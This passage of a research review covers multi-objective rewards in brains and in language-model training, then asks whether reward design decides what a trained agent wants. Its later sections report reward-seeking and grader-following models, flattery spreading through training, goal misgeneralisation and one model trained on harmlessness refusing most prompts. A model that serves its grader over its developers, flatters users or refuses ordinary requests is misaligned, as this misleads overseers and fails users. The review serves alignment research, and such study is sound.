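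Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, asked whether dopamine prediction errors also carry information about which flavour arrived. They recorded from 30 presumed dopamine neurons while rats drank grape or tropical punch. Individual neurons responded about equally to a switch in either direction, but the pattern across the group revealed the flavour in the first trials after a switch. In a similar experiment with people, brain scans distinguished unexpected sweet and savoury smells about 64% of the time, against 50% by chance.

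This error signal has several dimensions, but flavour was not a separate reward, because the rats didn't prefer any flavour over another. Learning from this signal would resemble learning with successor features, because a rat that had eaten enough chocolate could immediately place less value on a lever that delivers chocolate.

### Separate rewards for food and water

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, proposed that the brain uses a true vector reward. Like the agent with one learner for each need, theirs has a separate value function Vᵢ and a separate prediction error for each type of reward. But it weights each function by the current need mᵢ before adding them:

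V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

As with any fixed weights, one combined reward would do as well if the needs never changed. The difference appears when they do. Suppose one lever predicts 5 units of salt and another predicts 4 units of sugar:

| State of the animal | Weight on salt | Weight on sugar | Salt lever | Sugar lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1 | 1 | −5 | 4 |
| Short of salt | 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

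The reward-bases agent can reverse its preference immediately. An ordinary agent has stored only the values −5 and 4, so it has to taste the salt again before it can raise the −5. A successor representation, which forecasts visits to every state, can also adapt immediately, but it needs more memory. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three types of reward, the successor representation needed 1,296 numbers and the reward-bases agent needed 108, and they performed about equally well.

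Millidge and colleagues tested the idea on existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw cues for different amounts of juice or banana. All 19 neurons responded more strongly to more valuable rewards, as the common-currency account predicts. But in seven of them, the size of this effect depended on the type of reward. One neuron's firing fell below its baseline after a cue for the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of food and juice errors, so the data don't support a version of the model with separate neurons for each.

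The researchers call this test preliminary. Banana and juice also differ in taste and texture, so some of the variation could reflect sensory errors like those in the flavour experiments. Taste can't explain another result they cite, in which food and water delivered directly into the stomach increased activity in separate groups of dopamine neurons.

Fruit flies provide clearer evidence of specialized neurons. The mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain, has compartments that each receive signals from their own dopamine neurons. Different neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship or unpleasant events. Millidge and colleagues think this almost exactly matches the version of their model with separate neurons.

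Dopamine neurons can respond differently from one another without necessarily signaling separate rewards. In *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021) trained a simulated mushroom body to learn which smells predicted reward or punishment, without specifying what its 20 dopamine neurons should signal. The neurons developed varied responses even though the network's output in the basic task was a single number for how attractive each smell was. A reward prediction error appeared as a pattern across the whole group.

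### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment shows that a single stored value per cue is not enough. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. When one lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater soon flowed into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

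After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, although they had always found the salt disgusting. They didn't become more interested in the other two levers. Once the rats' salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

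An agent that learns only from prediction errors would have avoided the lever until it tasted the salt again. Adding the animal's salt level to the agent's state, as homeostatic models do, would not necessarily help, because the rats had never been short of salt before.

Reward bases can explain the result if the brain has a built-in forecast for salt. Robinson and Berridge instead suggest that the rats remembered the salty taste and worked out its new value when they saw the lever. This explanation doesn't require a separate reward for salt. The experiment therefore shows that the brain stores more about a cue than its value, but it doesn't show that the brain stores a vector of rewards.

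This flexibility also has limits. In earlier studies, salt-deprived rats had to taste salt in their new state before they would perform actions that had previously produced it. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats didn't need to because they had a distinctive cue, the lever. If the brain used reward bases to value all actions, the earlier rats shouldn't have needed to taste the salt first either.

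Dopamine neurons' responses to salt itself also depend on the body's need for it. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), tasting salt normally lowered rats' dopamine activity. After salt deprivation, it produced larger peaks than sugar had. A common currency could explain this if salt's value in that currency changes with the body's needs.

### Can dopamine carry several signals?

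A dopamine neuron's fibres branch widely, and dopamine spreads through the surrounding tissue, so signals from different neurons might mix. Wärnberg and Kumar simulated this problem in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023). Their network had to learn a pattern of movement in four dimensions. Each of four dopamine neurons signalled the error in one dimension and released dopamine at ten random points.

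The network learned better this way than when every striatal cell received the same signal. Using the same signal for every cell worked no better than having no learning in the striatum. The blurring did little harm because each cell received a different mixture of the four errors, and connections further along adjusted to the mixtures. The advantage disappeared when dopamine spread too far or hardly at all. When dopamine was slow compared with the movement, the network learned worse than it did without striatal learning, although fast changes at the connections could compensate.

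The simulation shows that a diffuse chemical could carry several numbers. It can't show that dopamine does so in real brains, because Wärnberg and Kumar assumed that the dopamine neurons already had a separate error for each dimension. The errors were also about movement rather than food or water.

### Many objectives, one choice

Vamplew and colleagues use animals as evidence against scalar rewards. Evolution may select only for reproduction, but an animal pursues food, water, company and sex as separate goals. Salt alone involves several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and sensors in the blood. The researchers also cite the theory of ten basic human values, which include security and benevolence. They note that dopamine signals errors, not the reward itself, so a shared error signal would not prove that an animal has only one objective.

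They accept that part of the frontal cortex may represent a common currency, but argue that the exchange rates between rewards change with context, such as hunger. This is a weak objection to scalar rewards, because a homeostatic agent's exchange rates also change with its needs, and its reward is still one number. An animal that can walk to either food or water, but not both, also has to rank them, so one final comparison can include many drives.

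That comparison doesn't show whether the animal learned about food and water separately. A homeostatic agent usually merges its needs before learning, while a reward-bases agent merges them afterwards. If needs stay constant, both can end up with the same values, so experiments have to change an animal's needs to distinguish the two kinds of agent.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. A large enough penalty for pain would make the agent respond to it immediately. The problem would be more serious if pain and hunger had different discount factors, since Pitis proved that, under his conditions, no Markov reward can consistently combine objectives whose discount factors differ.

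The brain may use more than one discount factor. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (2020) describes one presumed dopamine neuron in monkeys whose activity fitted a discount factor of 0.66, and another that tracked only immediate rewards. But both responded to the same kind of reward, so the finding doesn't show that pain and hunger have different discount factors.

### What animals can teach designers

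Animals show that a learner can change its priorities as soon as its needs change, without experiencing every outcome again. Designers can give artificial agents the same ability by using separate value functions, whether or not the brain uses them. They don't have to copy the brain's solutions to problems that computers don't have, such as slow chemical signals that spread through tissue.

Biology offers much less evidence about whether several rewards would make an artificial agent safer. Evolution shaped animals' drives for survival and reproduction, whereas designers want a robot to pursue its owners' goals and accept correction. Having many needs doesn't reliably protect animals from harmful motivations either. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the process that made a disgusting salt cue attractive could also intensify drug cravings, even when a person knows the drug will be unpleasant.

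## How are language models trained on several kinds of feedback?

A language model has no bodily needs to base rewards on, so designers usually base them on human judgements. For each answer, they can collect one overall judgement or several separate ones.

### From comparisons to one score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. After many such choices, designers train a reward model that gives each answer a score R. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a forecast of the rater's choice:

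P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance. The training loss is −ln P for the answer the rater chose, which is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting from the original model, partly because the reward model's scores become unreliable for unfamiliar text.

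*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organized, while the other refuses and explains the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second less harmful. A rater who has to pick one combines these judgements, and any judgement about truth, into a single choice, as the owner did when comparing two of the cup robot's trips.

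Designers can use a separate reward model for each quality, which delays combining the qualities into one score. For mathematics and code, they can also use a verifier, a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. Most systems then add the scores together.

### When separate rewards make no difference

If the weights are fixed, adding up separate rewards doesn't change what the model learns. In the simplest kind of policy training, the update for an answer is its reward times g, the change to the model's parameters that most increases the probability of that answer. With two rewards and weights w₁ and w₂, the updates add up to

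w₁r₁g + w₂r₂g = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)g

The right-hand side is the update for a single reward equal to the weighted sum. If the system samples different answers for each reward, the two sides can differ on any one step but agree on average. Subtracting the average reward doesn't affect the equality, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

### How normalization changes the balance

GRPO breaks this equivalence because it divides by the spread of total scores in each group of answers. Passing both tests can then earn no stronger signal than passing one, as the cup robot's two trips showed. Liu and colleagues therefore normalize each reward separately in their method, GDPO.

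GDPO still computes a weighted sum, but the weights change from question to question. It divides each reward by its spread, which has the same effect as dividing the reward's weight by the spread. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which eight are short enough and one is correct. The spread is 0.5 for length and 0.24 for correctness, so correctness counts about twice as much on this question. If eight answers were correct and only one was short enough, length would count about twice as much.

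A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the spread, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3.2 model. This restores the equivalence, and a pair of answers with totals of 0 and 2 then gives twice the signal of a pair with 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B, a small model that had to learn to use software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether it called the right tool correctly, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. The results are averages over five runs:

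| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure on format to unstable training. The rewards' scales may also have contributed, since the correctness reward could vary by six points and the format reward by only one. When all the answers to a question are equally correct, dividing by the spread magnifies any difference in format, which would otherwise stay small.

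Large rewards can also leave small ones with little effect in ordinary GRPO, especially when several large rewards rise and fall together, because they increase the standard deviation of the total reward, which GRPO divides by to compute the advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026) replaces this divisor with a measure based on the correlations between rewards, which doesn't depend on their scales. It still totals the rewards in the same way, so a reward that varies ten times as much as another has ten times the influence on the advantage.

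### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within the limit. The table shows accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
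| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models were less accurate on AIME than before training. Testing the three models on five mathematics tests gives 15 comparisons between the two methods. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15, and its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one.

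The models learned to keep answers short much more easily than to get them right. Under both methods, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. In tests on the 7B model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

A different rule worked better, in which only correct answers could earn the length reward:

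| Answer | Total with separate rewards | Total with the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. The new rule removes this incentive, and no weighted sum of the two original rewards can reproduce the rule. With GDPO, the rule raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than before training, although 12.3% of the answers were then too long. GRPO with the same rule reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers too long. A single number can still express the new rule, because the rule scores each answer on its own.

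In a coding test with a third reward for programs that ran without errors, models trained with GDPO solved about as many problems as those trained with GRPO, but with fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. On the CodeContests problems, 2.5% of programs had errors with GDPO, compared with 3.9% with GRPO.

In the same month, *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) also proposed normalizing each reward separately, because an easy format reward could otherwise dominate the total. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that searches for information.

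When *SAW* (2026) tracked a tool-using model trained with equal weights on its rewards, correctness levelled off early while format kept changing, so the easiest reward to learn isn't always format or length. Its method therefore changes the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* similarly shifts the emphasis to objectives the model has not yet mastered. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses five separately normalized rewards to train a model that suggests six ways to edit an image. The weights on length and diversity change during training, but the diversity weight is capped because too much pressure for diversity can make the model invent unrelated objects so that its suggestions look different.

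### A limit on harm

Dai and colleagues developed Safe RLHF to keep judgements of helpfulness and harm separate from the start. Raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another more often on the separate rankings (69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness) than on a single overall verdict (62%).

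The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training then maximized the language model's average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The Lagrangian method enforced the limit by increasing the penalty for harm whenever the average cost exceeded it.

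Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model considerably more helpful. Some of this improvement may have come from the new prompts and labels in each round.

A more direct test compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harm during training, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better compromises, but GPT-4 judged that they still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. An untested fixed weight might have done as well, since Safe RLHF's Lagrangian method also trains on a weighted sum at every step.

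*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews several later modifications of this approach. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

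### Balancing updates instead of rewards

A weighted sum of rewards can improve one objective at the expense of another. Gradient balancing tries to prevent this by comparing the parameter changes that each objective calls for. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and the most effective change was (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. These changes are the objectives' gradients. Their average, (1.5, 0.5), would improve helpfulness but make the model more harmful:

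| Update | Rate of change in helpfulness | Rate of change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +6.00 | −1.00 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| GAPO | +0.59 | +0.21 |

Multiple-gradient descent chooses the weighted average of the gradients that has the smallest length. This improves every objective at the same rate, unless no small change can improve them all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that an objective that has almost reached its best level then slows the others. Their method, GAPO, scales the gradients to the same length before averaging them. Every objective still improves, but those with originally larger gradients improve faster.

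They trained the model Mistral-7B on the data and scoring models from the Safe RLHF project. The table shows average scores on about 8,200 test prompts:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
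| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, though the scores came from the same two networks that provided the training rewards. GPT-4o also judged GAPO better than Safe RLHF on separate prompts.

Li and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B was already close to meeting Safe RLHF's limit on harm, so the penalty on harm fell quickly. Safe RLHF is not designed to reduce harm far below that limit, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But the limit applied to average harm, and nearly a third of the answers were still harmful.

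GAPO's guarantee that every objective improves is weaker in practice than in theory. Storing a full gradient for each objective takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues balanced the objectives using gradients from only the model's last layer.

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this large computation. For a single answer, each objective's gradient is the same list of numbers multiplied by that objective's advantage, so their method, PAMA, balances the advantages instead of the gradients. They estimate that choosing the balance for ten objectives and ten billion parameters takes about ten operations instead of a trillion.

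PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero. For a single answer, its formula then returns the smallest advantage. A joke with advantages of 2 for humour and 0.5 for length counts as 0.5, and a joke that is worse than average on either objective counts as zero. This resembles the worst-room rule for the cleaning robot.

He and Maghsudi tested PAMA by rewarding GPT-2 for long, positive text, GPT-2 XL for long, funny text, and LLaMA-2 7B for long, harmless text. PAMA balanced the objectives better than a fixed weighted sum or an approximate form of multiple-gradient descent. In the humour test, the weighted sum produced longer text but made little progress on humour. All three tests rewarded length, so they provide little evidence of how PAMA would handle the conflict between helpfulness and harm.

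### Averaging separately trained models

Another method, rewarded soups, merges the objectives after training. Designers train one copy of a model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then average their parameters:

parameters = λ × helpful model + (1 − λ) × harmless model

Changing λ later requires no more training, so two trained models give a range of compromises. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, these compromises were worse than those from models trained on both objectives. Even training on an ordinary weighted sum of the objectives did better, although each choice of weights required a separate run.

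Li and colleagues also tested a version of GAPO that lets users choose the weights. It beat ordinary weighted sums when the weights were fairly balanced (40–60%), but the weighted sums did slightly better when one objective had 80% of the weight. The researchers averaged the two specialist models in the table above, each of which scored very poorly on the other's objective. Averaging might work better with less extreme specialists.

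### Minimum levels without reward models

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, question whether users can say what a preference of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety means. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one main objective and sets minimum levels for the others. It learns directly from comparisons, without a reward model, so a minimum level can be a probability. For example, designers could require the model's answer to be less harmful than a comparison answer at least 60% of the time.

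Suitable minimum levels are hard to know in advance, so MOPO regularly resets each one to a fixed fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. It also estimates cautiously whether the model meets these levels, because a limited set of comparisons can make a model look better than it is. Like Safe RLHF, MOPO adjusts the weights on the objectives that have minimum levels during training, so each update still uses a weighted sum.

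Agnihotri and colleagues trained the model Zephyr-7B-beta on three objectives:

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO, which uses a weighted sum | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM, which takes the user's weights as input | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat the weighted sum on all three objectives. It scored higher than PARM on helpfulness and humor but lower on harmlessness, so neither was better overall. In tests with two objectives, MOPO's lead over PARM was sometimes smaller than the variation between runs. For instance, with the small model phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, compared with 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05.

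### One reward model for each principle

Helpfulness and harmlessness are themselves broad categories. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) divided human preferences into about a dozen narrower principles, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time, and Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle. The method, called MORLAIF, then combined the models' scores into one reward.

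The combined models predicted human preferences better than a single preference model did. A combination based on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single model based on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. In a test with over 4,000 human judgements, people clearly preferred a Llama-2-7B trained with MORLAIF to one trained with a single preference model. But when GPT-4-Turbo judged the outputs, the advantage shrank as models grew, so it may be small for today's much larger models.

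Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and a product. All of them beat the single preference model, but the differences among the seven were no larger than noise, possibly because many of the principles were correlated. If one answer is better than another on nearly every principle, its sum, median and lowest score will usually all be higher. Williams compared the resulting language models only for GPT-2-medium, so the choice of rule could matter more elsewhere.

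These results suggest that the benefit came from asking narrower questions, not from a better rule for combining the answers. Williams notes that a weighted sum could in theory be a single reward, but separate principles make the reward easier to specify.

Because the models were separate, Williams could also see that sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight when the weights were fitted to human choices. Williams took this to mean that raters had preferred the more sycophantic answers. Designers could set this weight to zero or reverse its sign without collecting new feedback. Doing so slightly reduced the match with the human choices, but it may bring the reward closer to what people want from the model.

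### Rubrics

A rubric divides a judgement further, into a checklist that can be specific to one question. A grading model scores each item, and the system usually adds up the points. For a question about chest pain, an answer might earn 5 points for advising urgent care and 2 for asking about other symptoms, and lose 4 for inventing a drug dose. An answer that advises urgent care but invents a dose scores 1, while one that only asks about other symptoms scores 2.

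Designers who think this ranking is wrong can change the points. They can also make urgent care a condition for earning any other marks, as Liu and colleagues did with correctness and length. The individual marks show why an answer scored badly, but the learning algorithm still gets one total unless designers pass the marks on separately.

Williams describes the compositional preference models developed by Go and colleagues (2024), in which a language model scores each answer on features such as helpfulness, specificity and factuality. A statistical model then learns from people's choices how much each feature should count, so designers don't have to set the weights themselves.

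### What laboratories do

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) summarizes how three Chinese companies combined rewards in 2025. Alibaba trained QwQ with verifiers for mathematics and code and with reward models, at different stages. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with verifiable rewards, a reward model and an explicitly weighted length reward. Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5V with a unified reward system that covered many kinds of task.

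These examples show that large developers use several sources of reward in practice, though they don't show what companies do for the strongest models of late 2026. The review describes the general approach as a carefully calibrated weighted sum, in which the main difficulty is keeping any one reward from dominating. It also reports one developer's finding that a weak reward for a single skill can disrupt training on other kinds of tasks.

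## Does the form of the reward decide what a trained agent wants?

A designer who rewards a language model for both correctness and honesty may hope that it comes to care about both, but the designer chooses only the reward. The model's motives are a by-product of how training changes its parameters, and researchers disagree about which motives to expect.

On one view, training tends to produce agents that pursue the reward itself, or the approval of whatever assigns it. Such an agent would have one main motive, however many things its designer had rewarded. Turner (2022) argues instead, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it, so training on a single number could give an agent many motives, each tied to particular situations. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, puts more weight on innate signals such as hunger and pain,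 and thinks their design strongly affects what an agent learns to want.

### Reward as a target or as reinforcement

Turner defines a reward optimizer by its choices. It reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing its task without getting reward.

Suppose a designer trains a robot by pressing a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that lead it to recognize rubbish and carry it away. The robot may later work out that the button causes these updates. In Turner's view, this gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about binning rubbish also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could make it care less about that.

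The usual counterargument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that pursue this above all else. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects.

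Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume it tries every action. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would have to become a drug addict, and that an AI that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

These arguments have limits, some of which Turner states. They concern methods that adjust the policy directly, and they don't analyse language models, which have learned from human text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner also expects generally intelligent agents to develop some desire for reward, though weaker than their other motives. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Reward is clearly the target for an agent that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest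 prediction, although its predictions may be wrong in new situations.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) allows both outcomes. In this model, a pattern of thinking spreads if it helps cause its own selection, and its final share also depends on how likely it was initially. For example, if a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, a desire to pass tests, to please the reward model or to get a high total could each do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds similar motives, such as wanting to be deployed, which would also give a model a reason to score well.

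### One outer signal, several inner ones

Evolution is the standard example of a single measure producing many motives, but it did so in two steps. Over many generations, selection for fitness produced several innate reward signals, such as hunger, pain and attachment. Each animal then learns from these signals during its life and acquires a much larger number of motives. A child who touches a hot stove, for example, learns to avoid stoves without knowing anything about reproduction.

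Singh, Lewis and Barto offered an explanation of the first step in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated the designer's measure of success, F, from the reward r that the agent learns from. The designer's problem is to find the reward whose agent does best by the designer's own measure:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(life of an agent that learns from r)]

This is the optimal reward problem. If the agent could learn and plan without limits, no reward would work better than F itself. A limited agent may do better with a different reward.

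Suppose a designer judges an agent only by how many meals it eats. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, every meal makes it thirsty, and it looks only one step ahead. If its only reward is 1 point per meal, it stops making progress after the first meal, because neither eating nor drinking would bring a reward on the next step. If the designer adds 0.5 points for drinking when thirsty, the agent alternates between food and water and gets a meal every two steps. An agent that looked two steps ahead would do this without the extra reward.

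Singh, Lewis and Barto found something similar in simulations of a learning agent that needed both food and water. Their measure of success depended only on hunger, but the best reward also depended on thirst. But a badly chosen inner reward can make an agent do worse. If every drink earned 2 points, whether or not the agent was thirsty, the agent in the example would drink forever.

Byrnes applies the same division to the brain. In this account, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate signals that genes largely determine, while the cortex and striatum learn from experience. The designers of a brain-like AI would have to write the innate part themselves, as evolution did for animals. Even in the same surroundings, an agent with signals for company and approval could then learn very different motives than an agent with signals only for food.

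Byrnes and Turner agree that agents trained by reinforcement learning don't automatically plan to maximize future reward. Turner thinks the choice of reward still matters, as a schedule for building good motives. He advises designers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize, because he doesn't expect training to produce an agent that maximizes it.

Vamplew and colleagues discuss whether an agent could derive several objectives internally from a scalar reward. For example, a cup robot rewarded only for deliveries may learn that a flat battery ends them, and come to value a full battery for its own sake. A scalar reward therefore doesn't restrict an agent to one motive. But the designers don't choose which extra motives appear or how strong they are, and a robot whose battery never ran low in training would have no reason to develop a motive to keep it charged.

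### Two rewards that never disagree

Adding rewards doesn't guarantee additional motives either. Suppose the cup robot gets 1 point from a sensor when a cup reaches the kitchen and 1 point when its owner says thank you. During training, the owner is always in the kitchen and thanks it for every cup, so each trip earns either (1, 1) or (0, 0). If the robot learns to value a delivery at *a* points and thanks at *b* points, any *a* and *b* that add up to 2 predict its total reward perfectly.

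After training, the owner moves to the study and gives thanks only for cups that arrive there:

| Learned values | Value of a delivery in training | Kitchen, no thanks | Study, with thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three robots looked the same in training, but the first keeps going to the kitchen, the second is indifferent, and the third goes to the study.

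A separate value function for each reward wouldn't prevent this. The two rewards were always equal, so the robot could base both forecasts on a single cue, such as the cup reaching a tiled floor.

Adding training trips on which the two rewards differ would help. If the owner sat in the study on one trip in fifty, a robot that cared only about the kitchen would sometimes expect 2 points in the kitchen and get 1, and training would correct the error. The robot could learn this from the total alone, so the improvement comes from more varied situations, not from having two rewards. Separate records of the two rewards would still help the designers, who could see that the rewards had never differed and arrange some trips on which they did.

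Traits that earn no reward at all can spread in the same way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For small training steps of size η, a simple version is

change in the average trait ≈ η × Cov(trait, reward)

The covariance between a trait and the reward is positive when the trait tends to accompany high reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and receive 1 point, while the others receive 0. The model flatters the user in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so flattery becomes more common even though it adds no points itself.

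Splitting the reward into two parts with the same total would give flattery the same advantage, because training on a fixed weighted sum is equivalent to training on its separate parts.

The paper illustrates the effect with a simple policy trained by GRPO on 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The researchers gave the actions a trait that was correlated with quality but was not part of the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the reward function was the same in every case.

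*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar ideas to a language model's training. It predicts how common a behaviour will become from how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gives it. The starting model was already a useful guide to safety-relevant behaviours, but reinforcement learning could greatly change how often they occurred.

A related equation predicted how much each component of the reward would improve. After the researchers fitted it to a single run, its predictions across 318 runs correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. In this equation, a component rises faster when its score varies more among the model's answers to the same question. If a model never answers some question honestly, a separate reward for honesty has no honest answer to reinforce on that question.

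### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have seen agents learn the wrong goal from a good reward, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in training.

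In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it was useful to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use. Training on a single reward had taught it to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were originally only a means to the reward.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one influence on the agents' behaviour. This makes an agent's goal harder to predict from the reward function, which doesn't show which features the agent will learn most easily.

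### Does a model follow its grader?

A small game-playing agent probably has no concept of a grader, so these experiments can't show whether it wants approval. Language models can reason about how their answers will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

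A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave alike when both favour the same thing, so it is hard to observe directly which one a model serves. The researchers therefore gave copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, such as single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

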